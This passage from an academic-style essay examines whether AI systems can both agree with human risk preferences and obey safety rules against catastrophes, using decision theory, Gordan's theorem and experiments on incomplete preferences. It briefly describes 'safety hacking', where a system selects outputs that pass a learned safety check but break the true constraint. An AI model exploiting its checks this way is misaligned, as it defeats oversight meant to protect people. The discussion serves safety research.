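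Skalse and Abate use "reproduce" to mean that the reward puts *all* policies in the right order. If the reward only has to make one particular policy optimal, a suitable one exists for any policy that neither randomises nor changes over time. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The same choice arises with compatibility theorems. No utility function can express certain safety requirements as a complete ranking, but those requirements are easy to satisfy if we care only about the AI's final choice in one known situation.

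Other results lie between these two tests. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express certain tasks, but it also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task can be expressed and, if so, build a suitable reward. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that multidimensional rewards can pick out every non-degenerate set of acceptable deterministic policies. A fixed reward can't capture constrained problems, so *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) lets the reward change. It treats these problems as a game between one player that chooses the policy and another that keeps adjusting the costs. Some training methods for AI systems use the same idea.

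### Almost every act has some chance of disaster

Moral philosophers met these difficulties in a different setting. Some ethical theories contain absolute prohibitions, such as Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral theories and Uncertainty*, asked in 2006 what such a theory should say when nobody knows whether an act falls under the prohibition. (This is Michael Smith, not Martin.)

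*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways a theory could apply a prohibition to risky acts. It might forbid any act with a nonzero chance of breaking the prohibition. But almost every act has some such chance, so a ban on convicting innocent people would prevent courts from convicting anyone. It might forbid only acts that are certain to break the prohibition, but then it would almost never apply. Or it might forbid acts whose chance of breaking the prohibition exceeds a set limit. Lexical safety corresponds to the first option, and the threshold constraint to the third.

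A limit on acceptable risk can give inconsistent verdicts when risks add up. In Jackson and Smith's example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Shooting a murderer is allowed, but shooting someone who doesn't know of the danger is absolutely forbidden. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is within the limit, but shooting both carries about an 11.6% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which exceeds it. The rule would therefore forbid shooting both skiers with a single bullet but allow shooting them separately. The 10% limit also looks arbitrary, since there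 is no obvious reason to prefer it to 9% or 11%.

One reply is to apply the limit to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer objects with the example of a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit. Over millions of trials, even this system would almost certainly punish an innocent person, so the rule would ban it. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If each juror has a separate limit, jurors who convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence last month need stronger evidence this month. An AI that runs as thousands of copies raises the same problem. A limit for each copy lets the total risk grow very large, while a shared limit makes each copy's choices depend on what all the others have done.

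Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 that the limit should apply to the risk imposed on each individual. Each skier's risk then stays within the limit, however many skiers there are. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, with a nuclear missile. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier must choose the missile, although it is certain to kill a million people. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to prevent catastrophes, which typically threaten many people at once.

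Another approach ignores very small risks. Smith considers a threshold of one in five million, so that a short drive to buy a friend painkillers can be worth a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal accident. But whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If ten of ten million identical pills are poisoned and the rest are painkillers, the chance of picking a poisoned one is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a one-in-ten-million chance, and we may ignore them all. If we also count each painkiller separately, we ignore every outcome and have nothing left to calculate with. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who ignores small risks becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

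Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and working brakes would need one. Picking a particular pill from a pile would not, so dividing the poisoned pills into separate outcomes makes no difference. This solution also has a drawback, because it treats equal probabilities differently. If only one of the ten million pills were poisoned, picking it would be as likely as the crash, but we could ignore only the crash.

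Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If certain harm counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a chance p of that harm counts against it with weight p × W. This is the finite penalty again, and when gains are bounded, it can preserve more of the absolutist's view than one might expect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives adds at most 100 to an act's utility, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never right, but an act that saves enough people can be worth up to about a 10% risk of killing one.

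The bound is hard to justify, though. Smith points out that if each additional headache has to count for less so that the total never reaches the disutility of a death, the theory values some people's wellbeing less than others'. Still, expected utility theory allows an absolute ban on *certain* catastrophe if gains are bounded, but it allows a ban on every *chance* of catastrophe only if the AI is indifferent between all safe lotteries.

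### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

All four demands take the list of catastrophic outcomes as given. The company listed a blackout lasting weeks, but it must also decide whether to list one that lasts three days or one that affects a single hospital. These decisions matter most under lexical safety. Suppose the list includes blackouts but omits a toxic leak from a chemical plant. The assistant would choose a plan certain to cause the leak over one that avoids it if doing so lowered the chance of a blackout by even one in a billion. With a finite penalty, an omission still does damage, but the leak's ordinary disutility can outweigh a tiny change in the risk of a blackout.

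A complete list may be impossible. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification can fully capture harm when the truth about harm lies outside it. Young's theorem is that the *mutual information* between a specification and the truth about harm (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is always less than the *entropy* of that truth (how uncertain it is). But in the proof sketch, Young assumes that the truth contains information missing from the specification, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In the grid case, a table that marks one of three outcomes as catastrophic captures the company's list completely.

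Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. Chemotherapy can be harmful or beneficial depending on the aim of treatment. A triage system told to minimise harm must choose between one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. Some harms, such as bias in an algorithm, are discovered only years later. Catastrophes are easier to recognise than harm in general, since few people would dispute that a blackout lasting weeks is a disaster. But people who agree about clear cases may still disagree about borderline ones, and a list of catastrophes can't include a type that nobody has thought of.

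Even with a perfect list, the AI has to recognise when an option could lead to something on it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate several outputs and pick the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass a learned safety test. It defines *safety hacking* as choosing an output that passes the test but violates the true safety constraint. A 1% limit has the same weakness, because the AI can apply it only to its own risk estimates, and the options it rates highest may be those whose risk it has underestimated.

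Whether safety can conflict with agreement also depends on who writes the list. If the engineer lists only outcomes they rank last, full agreement guarantees that catastrophes are not among the best outcomes, unless the engineer is indifferent between all outcomes. If the company or a regulator writes the list, it may include an outcome the engineer likes best. Full agreement would then violate even the weakest of the four demands.

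## When both demands can be met: the compatibility condition

Whether an AI can satisfy both the engineer and the company depends on how much risk the engineer accepts. The answer is almost trivial if the AI must agree with the engineer about everything. If it must agree only on a finite list of judgements, an exact test exists, based on a theorem about linear inequalities that Paul Gordan published in 1873.

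A simplified version of the grid case illustrates both results. Let the outcomes be *great*, *ordinary* and *catastrophe*, with utilities 1, v and 0. The human would accept a 0.001 chance of catastrophe to get the great outcome instead of the ordinary one. That gamble has an expected utility of 0.999, so v must be below 0.999. A safety rule requires the AI to refuse the same kind of gamble even when the chance of catastrophe is only 0.0001, so v must also be above 0.9999, which is impossible.

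Moving from ordinary to great gains 1 − v, and falling from ordinary to catastrophe loses v. The human's judgement implies that the loss is less than 999 times the gain, but the rule requires the AI to treat it as more than 9,999 times the gain, so no value of v satisfies both.

### Agreement about everything

Suppose the human's preferences satisfy the four axioms, so a utility function u represents them, and the safety demand concerns only how the AI ranks lotteries. Then there is a utility function that fully agrees with the human and meets the safety demand exactly when u meets the demand.

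The proof is short. If u meets the demand, we can give the AI u. Conversely, suppose some function w agrees fully with the human and meets the demand. Then w ranks every pair of lotteries as u does. The demand depends only on that ranking, so u meets it too.

The restriction to rankings excludes demands such as "the catastrophe must have a utility below minus one million", which depend on the choice of zero and scale. Demands about ratios of utility gaps are not a problem, because w is a rescaled copy of u by the uniqueness clause, which Li also proves in Lean.

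Suppose the human's v is 0.998. An AI that fully agrees with the human takes the gamble at any risk below 0.002, which breaks the rule. If the human's v is 0.99995, the AI obeys the rule, but only because the human would already refuse any risk above 0.00005. A compatibility theorem for full agreement therefore has to assume that the human is already safe, so it adds nothing to its premises. The same is true of the deference principle wherever it amounts to full agreement.

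### Agreement on a finite list

A more useful theorem is possible when the list of demands is finite. The list combines the human's judgements and the safety demands, each written as "p is strictly better than q", where p and q assign probabilities to outcomes. For each demand, the difference d = p − q has one entry per outcome, and u·d is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the utility of its outcome. The AI strictly prefers p to q exactly when u·d is positive. Every demand is therefore a linear inequality in the utilities, regardless of whether the human or the company made it.

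The example has three demands. Each lottery gives the chances of great, ordinary and catastrophe, in that order:

| Demand | Better lottery | Worse lottery | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts the gamble at 0.001 | (0.999, 0, 0.001) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.999, −1, 0.001) | 10,000 |
| Rule refuses the gamble at 0.0001 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.9999, 0, 0.0001) | (−0.9999, 1, −0.0001) | 10,000 |
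| Human prefers great to catastrophe | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 9 |

The preference for great over catastrophe must be listed, though it may seem obvious, because the other two demands are compatible without it. An AI that assigns utility 1 to catastrophe, 0.0005 to ordinary and 0 to great satisfies both. It takes the human's gamble because it ranks catastrophe highest, and it refuses the other gamble because the chance of catastrophe is too small.

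The compatibility condition is that no weighted sum of the differences is zero for every outcome, where each weight is zero or more and at least one is positive. A utility function that satisfies the whole list exists exactly when this condition holds. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, credit this result to Peter Fishburn (1975) and derive it from Gordan's theorem.

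With the weights in the last column of the table, the total for each outcome is zero. The sums are 9,990 − 9,999 + 9 for great, −10,000 + 10,000 for ordinary, and 10 − 1 − 9 for catastrophe.

We can treat these weights as 20,009 tickets in a box, with 10,000 for each of the two demands about gambles and 9 for the preference for great over catastrophe. We draw one ticket at random and give the AI the lottery it should prefer under the demand on that ticket. The AI then has 9,999 chances in 20,009 of the great outcome, 10,000 of the ordinary one and 10 of catastrophe. The chances are the same if we always give it the less preferred lottery, so an AI that met all three demands would have to prefer the overall lottery to itself.

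Bookmakers face a similar problem. *The uses of alternatives in economic theory* (Border, 2020) uses Gordan's theorem to show that either a bookmaker's odds correspond to probabilities or some combination of bets wins money whatever happens. Gamblers call such a combination a Dutch book.

The axioms also explain the conflict. The human prefers the 0.001 gamble to the ordinary outcome, and the rule ranks the ordinary outcome above the 0.0001 gamble. By transitivity, the AI would have to prefer the larger risk of catastrophe to the smaller one. But great is better than catastrophe, so by independence it would have to prefer the smaller risk. The list doesn't compare the two gambles directly, so a program that only checked whether the listed judgements directly break an axiom would miss the problem. Lim and Strzalecki show that this can happen with finite lists in general. Even without a safety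 rule, cycles and the Allais choices, which violate independence, also produce differences that sum to zero.

### Proof of the condition

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose that u satisfies every demand and that the weighted differences sum to zero for some choice of weights. If we multiply each inequality u·d > 0 by its weight and add the results, the total is positive, because at least one weight is positive. But the total also equals u·0 = 0, so the two suppositions contradict each other.

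For the other direction, suppose no weights make the differences sum to zero. Treat each difference as a point in a space with one coordinate per outcome, and let K be the set of all weighted averages of these points. K includes its boundary and doesn't contain the origin, so it has a point u nearest to the origin, at a positive distance. The coordinates of u are the utilities we are looking for.

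To see this, take any difference d on the list and move from u a fraction t of the way towards d. The new point is still in K, so it can't be closer to the origin than u. Its squared distance from the origin is

|u|² + 2t·[u·(d − u)] + t²·|d − u|².

If u·(d − u) were negative, this would be smaller than |u|² for small enough t. So u·(d − u) is at least zero, which means u·d is at least |u|² and therefore positive. The same argument works for every difference on the list, so u satisfies every demand.

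If the two numbers are swapped, the human accepts a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe and the rule requires refusal at 0.001. The differences for the two gambles become (0.9999, −1, 0.0001) and (−0.999, 1, −0.001). The middle column cancels only if their weights are equal, and with weights of 1 they add up to (0.0009, 0, −0.0009). Adding a positive multiple of (1, 0, −1) moves the total further from zero, so no combination cancels. Any v between 0.999 and 0.9999 meets both demands. With v = 0.9995, for example, the AI takes the gamble when the risk is below 0.0005 and refuses it when the risk is higher. The nearest point in the proof, rescaled so that great is 1 and catastrophe is 0, gives v = 0.99945, halfway between the two limits.

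If the human accepts a risk h for a certain gain and the safety rule forbids a risk s for the same gain, one utility function can satisfy both exactly when h is smaller than s. The two demands conflict when the human accepts at least as much risk as the rule forbids.

### Conflicts spread over several judgements

With more outcomes, a person's preferences can conflict with a rule even if they never accept a single risk as large as the one it forbids. For example, a fourth outcome, *good*, might lie between ordinary and great. The human accepts a 0.0006 chance of catastrophe to move from ordinary to good, and the same chance to move from good to great. The rule forbids a risk of 0.001 for moving from ordinary to great. The human's judgements give good a utility below 0.9994 and ordinary a utility below 0.9994², or about 0.9988. The rule requires ordinary to have a utility above 0.999, so it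 is compatible with either judgement alone but not with both.

This conflict involves four demands, again including the preference for great over catastrophe. A utility function can satisfy any three of them. Lim and Strzalecki prove that with m outcomes, any list of demands that no utility function can satisfy includes some group of at most m demands that conflict. A designer can therefore explain any conflict over four outcomes by pointing to at most four demands, however long the list is.

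If the human's judgements are consistent with one another and the safety demands are too, a combination that sums to zero must include some of each. Moving the safety demands to the other side of the equation shows that the two conflict because the human welcomes the same package of changes in probability that the rule forbids.

The theorem requires a finite list of demands. Lexical safety would make the list infinite, because the ordinary outcome would have to be preferred to the gamble at every positive risk, however small. Suppose the human also prefers great to ordinary. Any finite part of the list can then be satisfied by a v close enough to 1, but the whole list would require v to be both at least 1 and below 1. The list is therefore unsatisfiable, even though no finite combination of the differences sums to zero and the combinations only get arbitrarily close to it.

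### Weak judgements

An AI that is indifferent between all options satisfies any list of weak judgements ("p is at least as good as q"), so Lim and Strzalecki read every recorded choice as a strict preference.

Motzkin's transposition theorem covers lists that mix strict and weak demands. *Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) traces it to Motzkin's 1934 doctoral thesis. If the list has at least one strict demand, a suitable utility function exists exactly when no combination that puts a positive weight on a strict demand sums to zero. Weak demands can have any weight of zero or more. Judgements of indifference can also have negative weights, because they hold in both directions.

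Suppose both demands about gambles in the original example become weak. The conflict remains, because the preference for great over catastrophe is still strict and has a weight of 9. If that preference becomes weak too, the only utility functions that work are constant. A theorem that weak demands can be met would then be true, but an AI that satisfied them would be indifferent between catastrophe and every other outcome.

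Weak demands differ in effect from strict ones only at the boundary. If the human accepts a risk of exactly 0.001 and the rule forbids exactly 0.001, the strict demands require v to be both below and above 0.999. The weak demands permit v = 0.999, which makes the AI indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it, so someone would still have to decide which it does.

### Testing a list by computer

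*Linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, removes the need to search for the weights by hand. To test a list of strict demands, we restrict all utilities to between 0 and 1 and find the largest margin s such that u·d is at least s for every difference d. If s is positive, the demands are compatible and the program returns suitable utilities. The largest margin is 0.00045 in the swapped example, at v = 0.99945, and zero in the original example. For a mixed list, only the strict demands need the margin.

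A second linear program can search for the weights directly. Whatever the answer, one of the two programs produces evidence that is easy to check, either a list of utilities to insert into each inequality or a list of weights to add up.

The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. By contrast, Lim and Strzalecki calculate that checking a strengthened independence axiom on a list of n judgements could involve 2ⁿ·n! arrangements of the list. For ten judgements, that is about 3.7 billion.

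A list can also pass the test because its questions cannot reveal a violation. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes in each gamble at random from a continuous range, the answers are consistent with some utility function with probability one, whatever people choose. This is because each question involves new prizes, so nothing can cancel. They found no violations in choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, where the experimenters drew the questions this way.

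Adding the assumption that more money is better changed the result. Based on each participant's more frequent answer to a question, 2,035 of 4,741 people had faced questions that could expose a violation, and 414 of those 2,035 committed one. Like the preference for great over catastrophe, the assumption links otherwise unrelated judgements. A company that wants to know whether its users' judgements conflict with its safety rule should therefore ask about the outcomes named in the rule. If it asks about unrelated gambles, finding no violation is very weak evidence that there is no conflict.

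### Which demand should give way

When the test finds a conflict, it identifies demands that can't all be met, but not which one to drop. The designers can override the person, relax the rule, or treat the person's judgement as a possible mistake.

The case for overriding users is clearest when other people would suffer the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an AI that distributes power on an electric grid, whose choices affect millions of people. They argue that developers can limit reckless use by refusing to defer to users and by restricting their AI systems' attitudes to risk. Developers may also have reasons to protect users from themselves, although Clatterbuck and colleagues call this controversial. For instance, an extremely risk-seeking financial assistant might put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets.

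Small risks also add up across users. If a developer's assistant takes the 0.001 gamble for 100,000 people, the developer should expect about 100 catastrophes. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent decides on behalf of its individual user or of the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. From the designers' position, the total effect of all the decisions is what matters. Users may also want a common rule. If everyone can choose how selfishly their self-driving car behaves, each may choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer every car to be altruistic.

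Adding up the effects can also count against a cautious rule, however. In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma doesn't think this is irrational or immoral. But over 100 independent decisions, always choosing the certain option saves 100 people, while always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

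The same arithmetic applies to the human whose v is 0.998. In 100,000 gambles, about 99,900 people gain 0.002 each and 100 people lose 0.998 each, a net gain of 100. If everyone shares these utilities, a rule that forbids the gamble leaves them worse off on average by their own standards. The calculation is much less reassuring if the risks aren't independent. A flaw in shared control software could black out every region at once, leaving few gains to offset the losses. The calculation is therefore a better reason to relax a rule about separate, limited accidents than a rule about a shared disaster.

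Relaxing the rule is also attractive when the risk falls on the person who chose it. As Thoma points out, imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. A patient can reasonably accept a 0.1% risk of death for an operation that would restore their sight, but the engineer has no similar right to risk a region's electricity supply. Caution also has drawbacks. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a financial planner who is more cautious than the client lowers the chance of a loss but also the chance of a large return, so the client has grounds to complain.

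Before overriding anyone or changing the rule, though, designers should check whether the person meant what they said. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that when people treat small probabilities unusually, it is hard to tell whether they are expressing an attitude to risk or reasoning badly. The choice could also be a random error. Lim and Strzalecki explain that such errors reverse a choice more easily when the options' expected utilities are close, and for the human with v = 0.998, the gamble's expected utility is only 0.001 higher than the ordinary outcome's. Participants in choices13k faced each question five times, and only 2,183 of the 4,741 gave the same answer every time to at least two questions.

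A designer could tell the human that accepting the gamble treats the loss as less than 999 times the gain, and ask whether that is right. If the human withdraws the judgement, the conflict disappears without the designer overruling anyone. If the human understands the numbers and stands by the judgement, the designer can no longer plausibly call it a mistake, and has to choose between following the human's judgement and following the rule.

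Until the human answers, the AI needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes deciding as if the person had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless we know otherwise. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work should ask the passengers before driving them without seatbelts, but needn't ask before repairing the belts and arriving late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle treats losses as more serious than missed opportunities, which already assumes a strong aversion to risk. Even if we accept the principle, it requires caution only while the human's attitude is unknown. Once the human has confirmed the judgement, the principle supports following the human's own attitude to risk, so any case for enforcing the rule has to rest on something else, such as harm to other people.

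## Completeness: must people be able to compare everything?

The human in the three-outcome example had an exact tipping point. With v = 0.998, they would take the gamble at a 0.19% risk of catastrophe and refuse it at 0.21%. Few people know their preferences that precisely. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern conceding that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. The completeness axiom rules out such people. Without it, an AI has more room to be safe while agreeing with the human, but when the human can't compare two options, something other than their preferences has to determine the choice.

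### Incomparability and indifference

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. The *small-improvement argument* separates these cases. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates it with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album:

1. The person doesn't prefer the egg to the album.
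2. The person doesn't prefer the album to the egg.
3. The person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.
4. The person doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album.

If the person were indifferent between the egg and the album, then by premise 3 and transitivity they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, which contradicts premise 4. So the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, and completeness fails. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. With two pots of ten dollars, the person is indifferent, because adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it.

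Premise 3 is hard to deny. The main reply challenges the other premises and has two versions. On the *ignorance* version, the person has a preference but can't detect it. Perhaps the album is worth about forty dollars more to them. Premise 2 is then false, and premise 4 is true only because a dollar is too little to make up the difference. On the *vagueness* version, "prefers", like "bald", has no sharp boundary. Even when it isn't clear that the person prefers the album, it may not be clear that they don't, so nobody is entitled to assert premises 1 and 2 outright.

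The ignorance version is less plausible when the improvement is larger. Suppose the person still can't decide after we add $1,000 to the egg, or after we add it to the album instead. Whichever object they actually prefer, one of these additions widens the difference, so they must be unaware of a preference worth more than $1,000. That is possible, but it would be a strange kind of preference. The distinction matters for an AI because there is a right answer to discover if the person is merely ignorant, but not if they have a gap.

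Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute many gaps in people's preferences to values with no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country, with a severe risk of falling into poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedoms. Using a single utility function means assuming that an exchange rate between freedom and security always exists. They instead propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, combines the judgements as far as possible, and then decides, perhaps with some pairs of options still unranked.

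### Experiments on incomplete preferences

A person who can't compare two options will still pick one if pressed, so ordinary choices don't show that the person couldn't compare them. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, therefore gave participants a third answer, "I am indifferent", which left the choice to a fair random device. Each participant made 21 choices between an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and an urn with an unknown mix, with a €15 prize for drawing their chosen colour. Across these choices, the number of red balls in the known urn fell from 100 to zero in steps of five.

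Someone with a single tipping point should give that answer at most once, since swapping five balls breaks any tie. About half of the participants gave it repeatedly. Hardly anyone did when a safe payment replaced the unknown urn, so careless answering doesn't explain the pattern. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version, is more cautious. It describes the pattern as inconsistent with theories that combine completeness with *certainty independence*, roughly the independence axiom restricted to mixtures with a sure thing. These participants may therefore have complete preferences but violate certainty independence because they like tossing a coin.

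Nielsen and Rigotti asked more directly, by having 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, that they ranked the two exactly the same, or that they didn't know. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers and used the estimate to choose a gamble to pay out. "Don't know" answers didn't enter the estimate, so people had a reason to give one when any other answer would make the estimate less accurate.

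In this experiment, 39% of people answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have distinguished "don't know" from indifference. When a gamble appeared opposite itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". Ties were also more common between similar gambles, and "don't know" between dissimilar ones. Uncertainty about the odds explains little of this, because 37% still answered "don't know" at least once when Nielsen and Rigotti told them the exact probabilities. In a harder version, with hidden payoffs and convoluted formulas, 76% did.

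The same people also made every comparison without the option of a tie or "don't know". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and 95% of participants reversed at least one. Reversals were most common on questions where other participants answered "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of, although ordinary mistakes on hard questions would produce the same correlation.

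Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this payment scheme doesn't strictly reward honesty and gives people no way to express a wish to randomise. In their experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger. They could split a bet between the shapes, and they also stated which odds they considered as good as each bet, giving a range if they liked. The researchers tested whether any complete preference, even one that favours hedging, could explain the answers. None could in at least one round for 73% of people, or in 30% of the rounds in which people randomised. Because everyone wanted more money, the experiment detects uncertain beliefs rather than conflicting values.

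Studies that let people postpone a choice support the same conclusion. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), most participants who sometimes postponed departed from utility maximisation mainly by postponing, not by choosing inconsistently. People's answers also depend on how they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a study of two programmes for controlling pollution on a beach. When 104 people chose directly, 48% picked one particular programme, but only 12% of 170 people favoured it when they had to work out what would make the two equally good.

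These experiments make it hard to maintain that people can compare everything, even when only a few dollars are at stake. None of the experiments involved catastrophes. The jump from 39% to 76% suggests that gaps in people's preferences would be more common in complicated decisions about a power grid, but that is an extrapolation.

### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent a preference with gaps, but a set of them can. Let U be a set of utility functions. The person considers p at least as good as q exactly when

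EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every utility function u in U.

If some functions in U rank p higher and others rank q higher, the person can't compare p and q. Nielsen and Rigotti credit this approach to Robert Aumann, who dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 1962. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extended it in 2004.

The geometry of the compatibility condition explains why the axioms other than completeness give a set of utility functions. Each comparison can be written as a difference d = p − q, which is acceptable if p is at least as good as q. Independence implies that this depends only on the direction of d. Transitivity and independence together imply that two acceptable differences add up to another, so the acceptable directions form a convex cone, a wedge with its point at the origin. The theorem also needs a form of continuity that preserves "at least as good as" in limits,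 so that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space consists of the differences with u·d ≥ 0 for some utility function u. These functions make up U. Completeness would require the cone to contain at least one of each pair of opposite directions. Unless the person is indifferent between everything, the cone would then be a single half-space, which gives one utility function, up to the choice of scale and zero.

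In the three-outcome example, suppose the person's v ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999. A gamble between great and catastrophe with risk r has expected utility 1 − r. If r is at most 0.0001, the gamble is at least as good as the ordinary outcome for every v in the range, so the person takes it. If r is at least 0.01, the person refuses. At any risk in between, the person can't compare the gamble with the ordinary outcome. Lowering the risk from 0.001 to 0.0009 improves the gamble, but the person still can't compare the two, just as with the egg and the dollar.

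A safety rule that requires v to be above 0.999 would conflict with a human who has complete preferences and v = 0.998. It doesn't conflict with this person, because an AI with v = 0.9995 obeys the rule and agrees with every comparison the person makes. Gaps in preferences make compatibility easier because they remove demands from the list, which leaves fewer differences that could cancel. But they help only up to the edge of the range. A rule that required v to be above 0.99995 would still conflict with the person's acceptance of a 0.0001 risk. The deference principle leaves the AI the same freedom, because its equivalence to full weak agreement depends on transitivity, not on completeness.

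The drawback is that the AI's utility function contains choices the person never made. With v = 0.9995, the AI takes the gamble at a 0.03% risk and refuses it at 0.08%, though the person had no view about either. An AI with v = 0.991 fits the person's views equally well but accepts risks up to 0.9%, 18 times the first AI's limit of 0.05%. The limit comes from a designer's choice or an accident of training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that the same thing could happen on a larger scale, with an AI steering people towards particular careers or social structures before they have formed a preference about them.

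An AI could instead leave the person's preferences incomplete and ask them whenever the functions in U disagree. Here it would have to ask whenever the risk is between 0.01% and 1%, which probably covers most of the cases where anyone would want its help. It would also have no single utility function, so the usual kind of compatibility theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Even a set of utility functions may be too simple a model, because it still assumes transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports violations of completeness and transitivity together in its data, and notes that nobody has built a model of both within the standard framework of mixtures and independence.

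### Must a rational agent have complete preferences?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that an advanced AI won't keep gaps in its preferences, because an agent with gaps can throw away things it values. Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dollar, and can't compare the two together with the album. It may swap them for the album. It can't compare the album with the egg alone either, so it may then swap the album for the egg, losing a dollar for nothing. Ruth Chang suggested this *money pump* in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book that defends all four axioms with money-pump arguments.

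Thornley answers that the agent doesn't have to make the last swap. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg and the dollar, so it keeps the album. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices, this policy never makes it act against its preferences. Any option the policy forbids is worse than something the agent turned down, so anything worse than the forbidden option is forbidden too. The agent therefore never has to choose a permitted option that it likes less than a forbidden one. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops the idea into formal theorems.

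Gustafsson can reply with *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. It implies that an agent with the album should treat the offer of the egg the same whether it inherited the album or swapped something for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the policy gives strong reason to doubt this principle. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice, but in this case an agent that ignores the past loses a dollar.

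Another objection is that the policy makes little difference even if it works. An agent that follows it ends up with either the album, or the egg together with the dollar. An agent with complete preferences could end up with either one too, so one run of trades isn't enough to tell the two agents apart. They can be distinguished only if the agent following the policy chooses differently on different occasions, or if small improvements to an option don't change its choice.

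The title of Thornley's post makes a narrower claim, about theorems. AI safety writers have cited several "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own lights. According to Thornley, none of them proves this:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's similar theorem don't mention such strategies.
- Dutch book theorems constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.
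- The complete class theorem does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences at the outset.

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove, but they can't settle the empirical question of whether training will produce AIs with complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that for many utility functions, exact maximisation takes more computation than any realistic agent can manage. One proposal for making AIs accept shutdown relies on deliberately leaving gaps in their preferences.

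Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that someone could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other axioms. A compatibility theorem for a person with incomplete preferences requires slightly more, because the completed preferences must also obey the safety rule.

### Learning from forced choices

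The preference data that developers use to train language models generally come from people who must pick one of two answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that this can make a rational person look error-prone. They suppose that the person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, averages them with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is then approximately

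Φ( [t·Δ₁ + (1 − t)·Δ₂] / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

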